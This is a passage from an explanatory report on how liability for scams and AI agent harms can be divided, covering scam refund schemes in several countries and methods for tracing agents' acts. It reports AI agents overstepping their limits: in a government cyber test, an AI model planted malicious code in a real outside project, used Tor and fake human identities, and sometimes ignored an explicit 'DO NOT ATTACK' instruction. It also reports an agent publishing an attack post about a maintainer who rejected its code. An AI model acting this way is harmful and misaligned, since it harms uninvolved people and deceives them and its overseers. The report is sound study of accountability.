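A shortcut gives the same answer. The first $60,000 of the loss required both the operator and the platform, so each owes half of it, or $30,000. The other $40,000 required the carrier as well, so each of the three owes a third of it, or $13,333. In total, the operator and the platform owe $43,333 each, and the carrier owes $13,333.

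Now let the operator be judgment-proof. Under several liability, the victims recover $56,667 from the platform and the carrier and lose the remaining $43,333. Under joint and several liability they can recover the full $100,000, and the two companies have to divide the operator's share between them. The usual method is to divide it in proportion to their own shares:

Platform: $100,000 × 43,333 ÷ 56,667 = $76,471

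Carrier: $100,000 × 13,333 ÷ 56,667 = $23,529

The carrier now pays for part of the first $60,000, which it did nothing to cause. A court that can separate the two parts of the loss would normally make the carrier jointly liable only for the part it contributed to. The platform would then pay all of the first $60,000 and half of the other $40,000, for a total of $80,000, and the carrier would pay the remaining $20,000. In practice the parts are rarely this easy to separate, because nobody can say which victims would have ignored a call with a lower attestation.

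### Causal shares and fault

The Shapley method measures only what each party's involvement added to the loss. The operator who planned the fraud and the platform that played his recording owe equal amounts because the loss could not have happened without both of them. They still would if the operator had shown the platform expertly forged documents. The carrier's share would be $13,333 whether it signed the calls by mistake or took a bribe to sign them.

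The method also depends on who counts as a party. If the example includes the company that supplies the platform's electricity, without which nobody could have made any calls, that company owes $30,000 and the carrier only $10,000. That result is unreasonable, so someone has to decide which contributors did something wrong before calculating the shares. The shares also depend on whether a contributor was replaceable. If another carrier would have given the calls the same attestation, this carrier added nothing, and its share falls to zero.

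The operator would bear much more of the loss under a fault-based split. A jury might, for example, assign 70% of the blame to him, 25% to the platform and 5% to the carrier.

| Split, with the operator unable to pay | Platform pays | Carrier pays | Victims lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley shares, several liability | $43,333 | $13,333 | $43,333 |
| Shapley shares, joint and several liability | $76,471 | $23,529 | $0 |
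| Fault shares, several liability | $25,000 | $5,000 | $70,000 |
| Fault shares, joint and several liability | $83,333 | $16,667 | $0 |

The fault shares fit most people's sense of who deserves blame, but under several liability they leave the victims much worse off, because most of the loss falls on the person who cannot pay it. New Hampshire's rule would have the same result here, since both companies are below 50%. Fault shares can also charge a company for more harm than it added. If the jury had assigned 60% of the fault to the operator and 20% to each company, joint and several liability would divide the loss equally between the companies. The carrier would pay $50,000, although its attestation added only $40,000 to the loss.

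In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Guido Calabresi, a legal scholar and later a federal judge, argued that the law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them, and that one way to do so is to place a loss on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. Suppose the platform can prevent the whole $100,000 loss by spending $50,000 on reviewing recordings, and nobody else can prevent it for less. The platform saves money by skipping the review if it expects to pay $43,333 of the loss, but by doing the review if it expects to pay $76,471. Dividing a loss among several parties can therefore leave each of them with too little reason to prevent it.

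The cheapest way to avoid the loss is for the operator not to make the calls, but liability has little effect on an operator with nothing to lose. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff refined the test in 1972 by asking which party is best placed to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the answer. A court deciding one case seldom has good evidence on either cost, but a legislature or regulator can study thousands of cases and set each party's share before the next loss occurs.

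### Britain's equal division

Several governments have done this for payment scams. Britain's scheme covers authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which someone tricks an account holder into sending money. Under the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025), which took effect on 7 October 2024, the firm that sent the payment must refund the victim, normally within five business days. The firm that received the payment then reimburses the sending firm for half of the refund, even if neither firm did anything wrong.

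The sending firm may deduct up to £100 and does not have to refund more than £85,000 per claim. It can refuse customers who lied about being a victim, acted with gross negligence, or claimed more than 13 months after the last payment. Firms cannot use the gross-negligence exception or the £100 deduction against vulnerable customers. The scheme excludes international payments, money sent through a cryptocurrency exchange, disputes with genuine sellers, and larger businesses. The consumer group Which? (2026) adds that the scheme does not cover transfers between accounts at the same bank.

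An equal division matches the Shapley shares for two parties whose involvement was equally necessary. Calabresi's principle of placing losses on those who can most easily prevent them also supports charging the receiving firm a share. A scammer needs an account to receive the money, often one belonging to a "mule" who passes it on, and the firm that holds the account is well placed to notice. Before October 2024, receiving firms generally refunded nothing, while sending firms followed a voluntary code or their own policies. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, reports that in 2023 the code's members refunded 68% of their customers' losses and other firms refunded 17%.

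Victims now get more of their money back. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that in the scheme's first 18 months, firms refunded £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in qualifying claims. But only 301,500 of about 438,300 claims qualified. Frontier Economics used a broader measure that includes many scams outside the scheme, and found that refunds rose from 54% to 65% of losses. The rate at individual firms ranged from 21% to 94%, although some of that variation comes from differences in record-keeping.

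It is less clear how much fraud the scheme has prevented. Frontier estimated that the value of scams fell by about 21% from its 2023 level, or £73 million a year. Because the rule applied to every firm at once, Frontier had no unaffected group for comparison and relied on interviews and differences between firms. The five firms with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut those rates by between 52% and 94%, while the five with the lowest cut theirs by 23% at most. Stronger incentives should produce this pattern, but unusually high rates also tend to fall back towards the average without any change in policy. Frontier concluded that the scheme was "at least partially" responsible for the fall. The Payment Systems Regulator's announcement attributes the whole reduction to the policy, which is more than the evidence supports.

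The banks' own count appears to contradict this. Reuters reported that APP losses rose 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million (Seers, 2026). But UK Finance, the trade body that compiled the figure, dates a scam by when the firm closed the claim (UK Finance, 2026), while Frontier used the date of the payment. Victims of investment scams can take 18 months to report them, so many claims closed in 2025 were probably for payments made before the scheme began. UK Finance also counts business and international payments.

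APP losses rose another 22% in the first half of 2026, and the number of cases rose 25%, to 138,345, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Delay is a weaker explanation for this rise, because about 69% of the cases were purchase scams, which people usually discover when the goods do not arrive. Frontier's data on payments stopped in September 2025, so both accounts could be right. Fraud may have fallen after the scheme began and then started to grow again.

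Some scammers also seem to have moved to payments the scheme does not cover. Losses on international transfers from personal accounts rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, after several stable years. This matters for Frontier's assessment of whether the scheme was worth its cost:

| Item | Effect per year |
|---|---|
| Fall in scams that Frontier could measure | +£73 million |
| Firms' extra spending on prevention and administration | −£44 million to −£56 million |
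| **Net benefit before adjustments** | **+£17 million to +£29 million** |
| Likely fall in scams that victims had not yet reported | +£18 million |
| Growth in international scams, if the scheme caused all of it | −£39 million |
| **Net benefit after adjustments** | **−£4 million to +£8 million** |

The table leaves out refunds because they move a loss from customers to firms without reducing it. Frontier thinks the true balance is probably positive, since fraud would otherwise have grown. That is plausible, but it assumes growth that nobody could observe. The evidence that firms improved their controls is much stronger than the evidence that total fraud fell.

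The rules remain in force while the Payment Systems Regulator reviews them. It planned to consult on changes in December 2026 and decide in May 2027, according to its roadmap (2026). The government intends to merge the regulator into the Financial Conduct Authority, but the regulator keeps its powers until Parliament passes the necessary legislation (EconoTimes, *UK Regulators Leave MoU Unchanged as Planned PSR Consolidation Awaits Primary Legislation*, 2026).

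### Singapore's order of duties

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since 16 December 2024, makes a company pay for a scam loss only if it breached a listed duty. Fintech News Singapore describes the approach as a "waterfall". Investigators first check the bank or payment firm, which bears the whole loss if it failed in any of its duties. If it met them all, they check the mobile phone company, which bears the loss if it failed in its own duties. If both companies met their duties, the customer bears the loss, as Mothership's *S'pore banks & telcos may have to share losses of scams* (2023) explained when the government proposed the scheme.

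Among other duties, banks must send real-time alerts about outgoing payments and provide a way to report fraud at any hour. According to Reed Smith, the authorities also required banks to watch for suspicious transactions after a public consultation. Phone companies must block text messages that use a registered sender's name but arrive through an unauthorised route. According to The Asian Banker, banks come first in the order because they are gatekeepers for money leaving an account, while phone companies play a supporting role by carrying the text messages that banks send.

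A strict order is easy to apply, but it can excuse a careless company. Suppose a customer loses S$10,000 after her bank fails to send an alert and her phone company fails to block the fraudulent text. The bank comes first in the order, so it pays the full loss and the phone company pays nothing, even if the phone company's failure was worse. The more often banks breach their duties, the less financial reason phone companies have to comply with their own. Under the Shapley method, each company would pay S$5,000 if the loss would not have happened without both failures.

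The framework also covers only unauthorised transactions that result from phishing, in which an impostor gets someone to reveal their account details. Customers who send the money themselves get nothing under it, and Deloitte lists malware and offline scams among the exclusions. There appear to be no public totals of how often banks or phone companies have paid, so it is hard to tell whether the order of duties has helped many victims or mainly clarified when companies owe them nothing.

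### Australia and the European Union

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework includes social media and other digital platforms from the start. The government designated parts of the banking, telecommunications and platform sectors, effective 23 May 2026, according to HSF Kramer (2026). Companies in those sectors must take steps to prevent, detect, report, disrupt and respond to scams. A victim can complain to the company and then to the Australian Financial Complaints Authority, an independent dispute-resolution body that the companies had to join by 1 September 2026. Most of the other duties begin on 31 March 2027, according to ASIC's *Scams Prevention Framework*.

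Compensation will normally depend on a company's failure to meet its duties. Victims will also have a right to sue for damages, and courts can impose civil penalties of up to A$50 million per contravention, according to Gilbert + Tobin (2026). The main exception would be for small losses. Under a government proposal still in consultation when Baker McKenzie (2026) described it in June, victims who can verify a loss below A$3,000 would automatically receive compensation without a full investigation. Automatic compensation would save money when an investigation costs more than the disputed sum, but companies that had met all their duties would sometimes have to pay.

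The framework does not apply when a criminal takes money without the victim doing anything, as in pure hacking. It has no results yet because the main duties have not started. However, Australian regulators can already act against banks under older laws. Financier Worldwide's *Australia’s world-leading scams prevention framework is nearing implementation* reports that one bank received an A$35 million penalty for failing to prevent scams.

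Under payment rules the EU agreed in November 2025, if a scammer pretends to work for a customer's bank or payment firm and tricks the customer into approving a payment, the firm must refund the full amount. To qualify, the customer must report the fraud to the police and tell the firm. An online platform must in turn reimburse the payment firm if the platform failed to remove the fraudulent content after being told about it, according to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*. Ecovis' *RegRally Insights* (2026) adds that payment firms will also be liable for other scams in which the customer approved the payment if the firms' fraud controls were inadequate.

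MLex's *Revised EU payment services rules formally approved by lawmakers* (2026) reports that the European Parliament's economic committee approved the text on 5 May 2026. The rules should apply about 21 months after official publication, so refunds under them cannot begin before early 2028.

Small differences in these triggers determine whether a victim gets any compensation. Suppose a scammer clones a young man's voice, calls his grandmother, and persuades her to send the equivalent of £5,000 to a domestic account at another bank.

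| Scheme | What she could recover |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Normally the full sum, less a deduction of up to £100; the two payment firms split the cost |
| Singapore | Nothing, because she authorised the payment |
| Australia | Compensation if a bank, phone company or platform failed in its duties, once those duties begin in 2027 |
| European Union | No automatic refund, because the caller imitated a relative and not her bank; possibly a claim over the bank's fraud controls, once the rules apply |

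### Do refunds make customers careless?

People who expect a refund may take less care. This objection applies most to the British scheme because it disregards ordinary carelessness. Under comparative fault, a customer who bore 20% of the blame would lose 20% of her refund, but under the British rule she loses only the £100 deduction unless she was grossly negligent.

The figures so far show little sign of a problem. Firms rejected 3% of claims in the first 18 months, and 2% in early 2026, because the customer had not taken enough care. They rejected only about 0.2% because the claimant had committed the fraud. In a January 2025 survey, just 24% of consumers knew the scheme existed. Among victims, 85% report long-term effects beyond the lost money, such as distress and lost confidence.

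The rejection rate is a poor measure of carelessness, though. Firms told Frontier Economics that they find the exception hard to use even when they think a customer was reckless. Their practice also varies widely, from firms that rejected no claims on this ground to one that rejected more than a quarter. The survey result is more persuasive, because a refund cannot make people less careful if they have never heard of it. But for the same reason, the survey does not properly test the objection. It took place three months after the scheme began, and behaviour could change as more people learn about the refund.

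Less careful shoppers or more fraudulent sellers could equally explain the growth in purchase scams in 2026. Differences in how often firms apply the £100 deduction could help distinguish between them. Firms outside the old voluntary code apply it in 93% of cases, compared with 53% for the code's former members. If refunds encourage carelessness, small purchase scams should have grown faster at firms that apply the deduction less often, after allowing for differences in their customers.

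### The companies these schemes leave out

Banks complain that they alone pay for scams that begin elsewhere. Business Quarter reports that in the first half of 2026, 58% of British authorised push payment (APP) fraud cases started on online platforms and 16% through phone companies, and that each route accounted for 33% of the money lost. UK Finance says that refunds by banks are "not stopping fraud". Its members would pay less if others shared the cost, but earlier research by the regulator found a similar pattern, with 69% of cases and 30% of losses beginning online.

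The company where a scam starts may not be the one that can prevent it most cheaply. A platform can stop thousands of people from seeing a fraudulent advertisement by checking the advertiser once, whereas banks have to catch the resulting payments one at a time. But a bank can see that a customer is about to send her savings to a new account, which the platform normally cannot. Nobody has published a good comparison of what the two kinds of check cost, and Frontier was not asked to make one. The current British rule probably gives platforms too little reason to act, because they bear none of the loss and may earn money from the advertisement.

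If the platform's part was as necessary as each payment firm's, the Shapley method would charge each of the three a third of the loss. For scams that started online in the first half of 2026, the platforms' share would have been roughly £35 million. That is a small sum for companies as large as Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, but it could still change their decisions if the charge for a fraudulent advertisement exceeded what the advertiser paid to run it.

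The EU's approach is more cautious, since a platform pays only if it leaves up content that someone has reported. Under this rule, the platform owes nothing for losses that occur before the first report, so it has little financial reason to look for scams itself. Other laws may give it one. On 3 December 2026, PYMNTS's *EU Wants Meta to Beef Up Anti-Scam Protections* (2026) reported that the European Commission had accused Meta of failing to protect its users from scam advertisements. Britain has not added platforms to its refund scheme, but the regulator plans to publish data on which platforms and services fraudsters use most. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) calls on Ofcom to impose the strongest prevention duties on the largest platforms.

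None of the four schemes charges a company merely for developing the AI model a scammer used. The EU rules cover the widest range of businesses, and PwC Legal lists phone makers, search engines and hosting providers among those affected, but not model developers. One reason is that the bank handling a claim and the victim usually can't tell which software produced a voice on the phone, whereas the bank knows where the money went and the victim may remember which website the advertisement was on. The claims data also do not show how many scams used AI. Which? and Frontier both say that AI is making scams more sophisticated, but neither measures how much it adds to losses.

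Without those facts, a regulator could not calculate a developer's causal share. It could instead charge every commercial developer a levy to help pay for refunds, which would not require identifying the software used in each case. But unless the levy varied with safeguards, a developer that verifies consent before cloning a voice would pay at the same rate as one that only asks users to tick a box. The levy would also miss scammers who run a downloaded model on their own computers. Singapore's method may suit developers better, because an investigator can check whether a company carried out a listed duty without estimating how much of the loss it caused. The investigator would still have to identify the product, so the method would work only for services that keep records linking a recording to an account.

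## Tracing an AI agent's act through its supply chain

An AI agent usually leaves more records than a cloned voice on a phone call, which carries no record of the account that made it. The agent works by sending requests to other companies' systems, and many of those companies keep logs, though each logs only its own part of the work.

An agent is an AI model plus software that runs the model in a loop. The software gives the model a task, and the model replies with a next step, such as a web search. The software carries out the step and sends back the result, and this repeats until the task is done. Six kinds of parties can be involved in a single act: the model developer, the maker of the agent software, the providers of tools and data, the hosting company whose computers run the agent, the operator, and the outside service the agent acts on. One company may fill several of these roles,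 and an operator who runs the agent on a laptop needs no hosting company.

### One purchase and six sets of records

In an invented case, a landlord tells her AI agent to buy the cheapest gas heater that can arrive by Friday, and not to bother her with questions. The agent uses a product-search tool, which reports no safety problems, and orders a heater from an online shop. The manufacturer had recalled that heater three weeks earlier. It leaks carbon monoxide, and a tenant ends up in hospital.

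| Party | Record it may hold | Question the record answers |
|---|---|---|
| Online shop | Order, card, delivery address | What was bought, and who paid? |
| Operator (the landlord) | Instructions and approvals | What did she ask for? |
| Maker of the agent software | Software version and default permissions; sometimes a log of each step | Could the agent pay without asking her? |
| Tool provider | The search and the result it returned | What did the tool report about safety? |
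| Model developer | Text sent to the model and its replies, by account | What had the model read when it chose the heater? |
| Hosting company | Customer account, payments, running times | Whose agent was running? |

An investigator would start with the shop that sold the tenant's heater, because it has a record of the order. The payment card on the order identifies the landlord. Her instructions show that she never asked for a recalled heater but did tell the agent not to check with her. The tool provider's log shows that its list of recalls was a month old. The model developer's log might show that the model read a customer review mentioning the recall but chose the heater anyway.

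The shop could not have worked this out alone, and may not know that an agent placed the order. The model developer can see the text but may never learn whether the purchase went through. The hosting company's records add little because the card already identifies the landlord. They would matter a great deal if the agent had paid with a prepaid card under an invented name.

Many agents store their most complete log on the operator's machine, where the operator can delete it. The other companies' records then serve as a check, much as Life's emails would have exposed Steve Kramer even if he had destroyed his own copies.

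### The phone network as a model

Each of the main tools against illegal robocalls has a rough counterpart for agents.

| Phone network | Counterpart for agents | What it would establish about the heater |
|---|---|---|
| Signed attestation of the caller's number | Signed identifier sent with the agent's requests | An agent placed the order, and a named company vouches for it |
| Traceback | Requests for each company's logs | How the agent came to choose this heater |
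| Know-your-customer duties | Account checks by developers, hosts and outside services | Who the operator is |

Like a level A attestation, an identifier can be accurate even when the agent it identifies belongs to a fraudster, or is honest but about to buy a dangerous heater.

Log requests match traceback less closely here. A traceback follows a single line of companies, but an agent's trail branches, because the choice of heater drew on a model, a search tool and a shop's web page at the same time. Phone companies also pass speech along without altering its meaning, so the caller is normally whoever chose the message. The companies behind an agent help shape what it does, so an investigator who has identified all of them still has to work out whose part caused the harm.

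Of the measures used against robocalls, account checks carry over best to AI agents. A model developer or hosting company with paying customers can verify those customers much as a phone carrier can, and it can close accounts that cause trouble.

### Where the comparison fails

An ordinary phone call has to cross the networks of phone companies, which regulators can register, fine and disconnect. Agents have no equivalent common carrier, a company that carries traffic for the public. Internet providers carry an agent's requests, but encryption hides most of the content from them, and an agent's visit to an online shop can look like anyone else's.

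There is also no traceback service for AI agents, with a regulator to enforce a deadline for answers. Someone harmed by an agent can ask a court for subpoenas, but that is the slow method that traceback replaced for robocalls, and some of the companies may be abroad.

The developer of a downloaded model has no account records of the people who use it, whether the model clones a voice or runs the landlord's agent. The download site might have a record that thousands of people took a copy, but that would not help to find one of them. If an agent buys something, the shop would still have records, so that agent is easier to trace than one that only publishes or sends messages.

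Agents can also work in groups. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a financial report that no single agent could produce. One agent coordinates, another gathers news and company filings, another extracts the figures, and another analyses them. If the report gives the wrong revenue, any of these agents may have introduced the mistake, and each may have a different operator and model. Tomašev and colleagues warn that the problem of many hands makes accountability hard to track in such systems and that central oversight may be impossible.

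Their remedy is to have agents trade inside controlled markets, separate from the open internet. Agents would get outside data through vetted gateways, and a person would check payments, code and messages before they took effect. This would re-create something like a phone carrier, because every act would pass through a point that someone supervises. It would also remove much of what makes agents useful, since a landlord who has to approve each purchase might save little effort by having an agent order the heater.

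### The UK test of July 2026

The best-documented harmful act by an agent took place in a government test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. In July 2026 it gave agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network and ran it 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 10 runs in which an agent acted against real people or organisations on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5, made by the American company Anthropic, took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of 43 runs.

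The most serious run involved GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. According to Anthropic's reconstruction, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026), Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It then found that a machine in the exercise contacted GitHub, and tried to plant malicious code in a project there so that the machine would download it. The project's developers had no connection to the test. Mythos 5 opened an account through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, submitted the code and emailed the project's maintainers while posing as a human. After an outside developer warned the maintainers, it created another false identity to vouch for the code. The maintainers rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

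AISI was both the operator and the tester, and its choices contributed a good deal to what happened. It gave the agents open internet access, switched off the filters that normally block hacking, and had no monitoring designed to watch the runs live. In some runs, including this one, the instructions wrongly ruled out the intended solution. AISI also did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it thought models trained to behave well would not need such instructions. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, called the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet and the missing filters. He is right about the risk, but the faulty instructions do not explain every case, since AISI reports that in some runs the agent went out of bounds even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

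Anthropic contributed by training the model. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes this and some related incidents to a failure of operational security and to two faults in the company's models: "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in earlier documents about its models, so it knew of the general tendency. But according to Bot Mutiny, it had never seen a model use this kind of deception on real people, so it is less clear that it should have expected fake identities. Anthropic also says that the safeguards on its public model, Fable 5, would have flagged the behaviour at once. AISI had turned those safeguards off using its access as a trusted tester, so AISI and Anthropic partly share responsibility for that decision.

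Both organisations replayed the run with simulated tools, changing one thing at a time, to find out what the model itself contributed. In Anthropic's replays from early points in the run, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time. The rate fell to 13% when researchers edited its earlier reasoning to mention that real people might be harmed. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped in only 2% of replays, or 5% if the researchers made clear that the developers were real.

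*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's version. AISI restarted the run just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, and rewrote the model's summary of its progress to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real outsider. With all 16 included, the model continued the attack in every observed sample. When asked directly, it usually said that an attack would harm a real person. AISI then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Anthropic made the edit that produced its drop from 83% to 13% before the attack began, so that result need not conflict with AISI's. The late replays agree with each other, and they fit Anthropic's suggestion that the model builds up a kind of momentum.

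AISI also put eight models through 100 invented scenarios of the same type. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six in between 0% and 8%. Since every model faced the same scenarios, the differences must come from the models, and therefore largely from how their developers built them. It is harder to conclude that the newer models are safer, because Anthropic's later models more often suspected that the exercise was a test of their conduct, and Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell whether those models would behave as well without that suspicion. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it stated that the results from its tools were fabricated.

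AISI, the tester, could have prevented the attack on the GitHub project by denying the agent internet access, and the developer could have prevented it by giving the model better judgement. AISI's precaution was easier to take, and AISI has since adopted it. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports tighter controls on internet access and live monitoring of tests.

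The investigation went well because the operator wanted the facts known. AISI noticed Tor traffic leaving its own systems, stopped every run within an hour and had complete transcripts. It then agreed with Anthropic that a few researchers on each side could read everything and a larger group could read redacted copies. It is also giving access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for an independent review. The maintainers, by contrast, had only the names of people who did not exist, and GitHub's connection records would have led to Tor. If a criminal had been running the agent, investigators might not have been able to trace it any further.

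All of this cooperation was voluntary. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models. In September, between the incident and the two October reports, Anthropic reportedly left AISI out of pre-release testing for the first time (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

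Logs also help only if someone reviews them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which its models broke into real systems. An outside partner had built the tests and mistakenly connected them to the internet, which added another company to the chain. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the cases. The fourth, from January 2026, came to light only in August, while the company was gathering files for METR.

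### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh had no cooperative institution to deal with. He is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a popular tool for drawing charts in the Python programming language. In February 2026 he rejected a code change from an account called MJ Rathbun because the project wanted a human to be involved in such contributions. The account belonged to an AI agent, which looked into his past work and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and of protecting his own position. Shambaugh described the episode on his website in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

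The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that people can install on their own computers without telling anyone who they are. About a week after the post, someone anonymously came forward as the operator. This person described the agent as a social experiment and said they had not reviewed the post before it appeared. They also released the agent's personality file, which encouraged it to hold strong opinions and not to back down.

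The public therefore has the operator's account but doesn't know who the operator is. The account is plausible, but it comes from the person with the most reason to play down their own part, who could also have edited any files before releasing them. A full log of the agent's steps would show whether a human ordered the attack, but the operator is the person most likely to have it.

The story could have been checked against GitHub's account records and the logs that the model developers presumably kept. But the operator said that the agent switched between models from several companies so that none of them could see everything it was doing. Shambaugh would have had to identify those companies and get a court to order each one to search its logs, which is a lot of work for a dispute over a blog post. Kramer was much easier to find because his calls crossed regulated networks and his consulting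 business was well known.

### Identifiers and delegation records

Alan Chan and colleagues proposed in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) that each running copy of an AI system should have its own identifier, so that people can tell apart two agents built on the same model. The identifier could link to information such as the agent's past incidents. Their related paper, *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), combines identifiers with activity logs and live monitoring, and suggests that hosting companies and tool providers could help where the developer cannot see what an agent is doing.

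A simpler kind of identifier is already in use. Under Web Bot Auth, a draft internet standard, the company behind an agent signs the agent's web requests, much as a carrier signs a call. OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests with the underlying method in 2025, and Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic, recognises such signatures. The heater shop would learn from the signature which company's agent had placed the order, but not which customer the agent was acting for.

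A delegation record covers the missing step by showing who authorised the agent and within what limits. Tobin South and colleagues' *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes extending the standards that let people log in to one website with an account from another. One digital token identifies the user, a second identifies the agent, and the user issues a third that specifies what the agent may do. If the agent passes part of the job to another agent, the limits can carry over.

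Payment companies have the strongest commercial reason to adopt something similar, because they need to know whether a customer really agreed to a purchase. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025 with more than 60 partner organisations. The protocol records a purchase in signed "mandates", one stating what the user asked for and another fixing the exact goods and price. The next month Visa introduced a protocol that helps shops recognise approved shopping agents. Both schemes are voluntary. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology was still asking how organisations should identify agents and control what they may do.

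In the heater case, a signed mandate would settle whether the landlord authorised the purchase, but it would not reveal the out-of-date recall list or the review that the model ignored. These schemes would not have caught MJ Rathbun either, since an operator who wants to stay anonymous will not sign up. A website could turn away unsigned agents only if it could recognise them as agents, and Mythos 5 got its GitHub account by passing as a person.

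### The responsibility tensor

Signatures and logs can establish what happened without showing how much each party contributed to it. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls for agents to produce records from which each party's contribution could be calculated. "Provenance" here means a record, kept from the design stage onwards, of which component did what and who was responsible for it.

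The calculation begins with a party's causal contribution to a harm:

**Contribution = chance of the harm as events happened − chance of the harm without that party's relevant decisions**

Suppose investigators replay the heater purchase many times, changing one decision in each set of replays.

| What changes | Chance of buying the recalled heater | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | |
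| The tool provider keeps its recall list current | 20% | Tool provider: 60 points |
| The agent software asks for approval before paying | 40% | Software maker: 40 points |
| The landlord does not forbid questions | 60% | Landlord: 20 points |

The contributions add up to 120 points, because some of the changes would have prevented the same purchases. Dividing each by 120 gives the tool provider 50% of the responsibility, the software maker 33% and the landlord 17%.

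The next step in the scheme is to determine what each party could reasonably have foreseen. A party that could not have foreseen the harm bears no responsibility, however much it contributed. The test is what a well-informed party in that position should have expected, so a company cannot avoid responsibility by keeping poor records. Any remaining responsibility goes to institutions, such as regulators or standards bodies, that could have closed the gap and did not.

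The responsibility tensor is a three-dimensional table of the results, with a row for each party, a column for each harm and a layer for each kind of responsibility. Hu and colleagues use eight kinds: law, morality, standards, regulation, ethics, values, practice and professionalism. Each kind gets a weight, the weights add up to one, and a party's overall share is the weighted average across the layers.

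The definitions leave some important choices open. If the landlord could not have foreseen the danger, her 17% could pass to institutions, or the two companies could split the whole responsibility 60 to 40. The formula permits both because it fixes the ratio between the companies' shares but not their total. The shares also depend on the weights. Suppose the tool provider scores 0.7 for practice and 0.3 for law. With equal weights its share is 50%, but if law counts three times as much as practice, its share falls to 40%. This is hard to reconcile with the rule that shares should follow causal contribution, because nothing about the heater has changed.

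Duplicate causes are another problem. If two search tools both had outdated recall lists, and the agent would have trusted either one, correcting only one list would not have prevented the harm, so each provider's contribution is zero. The Shapley method would split the responsibility between them.

The July replays show that investigators can estimate numbers like these for a real incident. Adding one reminder to the model's reasoning cut the rate of attack by 70 percentage points. But the formula does not settle who is responsible for that difference, because AISI could have put the same reminder in its instructions and Anthropic could have trained the model to think of it unprompted.

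Nobody has yet tested the tensor's shares. Hu and colleagues tested an earlier step, in which monitoring software watched agents work on four sets of standard tasks and predicted which attempts would fail. Its predictions were much better than chance. On web-browsing tasks, it put the risk of failure at 51% when an agent typed a poorly aimed search about a quarter of the way through. Such warnings could let someone stop an agent in time. In their worked example, Hu and colleagues then attribute the poor search to the developer of one of the agent's add-ons, for failing to set limits on searches. That may be right, but it is their own judgement, because the monitor had found only that such searches often come before failures. They fill in part of the tensor by naming parties, but don't assign them numerical shares.

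### Privacy and cost

Unlike the call records used in a traceback, an agent's log may contain private content, such as the operator's emails, bank balance or medical questions. Investigators often need that content to find out why the agent acted as it did. The arrangement between AISI and Anthropic is a partial solution, giving a few people full access and the rest redacted copies. A company could also answer a narrow question, such as whether any of its accounts sent a particular message, without handing over the log.

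An identifier that never changes would let shops and websites follow a person's agent everywhere. The solution usually proposed is to give the agent a new identifier for each service and let only the issuing company link them, when a court orders it. This would protect most people from tracking by shops, but the issuer would have a sensitive list to guard, and its honesty would matter as much as a phone carrier's does now.

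Keeping logs for only a short time also protects privacy, but it can leave a victim without evidence. Developers have often deleted business customers' prompts after about 30 days. If the landlord's heater sat in a cupboard until winter, the record of what the model had read could be gone before anyone was hurt. A sensible compromise would be to keep records of payments, published posts and messages to strangers for years, and delete the rest on the usual schedule.

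One objection is that record-keeping slows useful products and favors large companies. Hu and colleagues reply that distrust is holding agents back more than missing technology is, so good records would speed up adoption. The surveys they cite give this only mixed support, because many businesses are evidently willing to go ahead without these records. In one survey, 79% of senior executives said their companies were already adopting agents. In another, 23% of respondents were expanding their use of agents and 39% were experimenting with them.

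Much of the cost of logging lies in searching the logs, and most logs will never need to be searched. After the fourth break-in surfaced, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and had its model review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, which few other companies could afford. An investigator who starts from one order number or one blog post has far less to search. Small developers could manage a search of that size if agent software wrote its log in a common format by default. The volunteers behind free software could add this feature, but they could not stop an operator from switching it off.

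## Who is liable in law for an AI agent's acts

Even a complete log of an agent's steps may not settle who should pay for the result. In the heater example, the injured tenant would normally sue the manufacturer, or the shop that kept selling the heater after it was recalled. If both have gone out of business, that leaves the landlord who ran the agent and the companies whose software and data it used, and none of them picked that heater.

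### The responsibility gap

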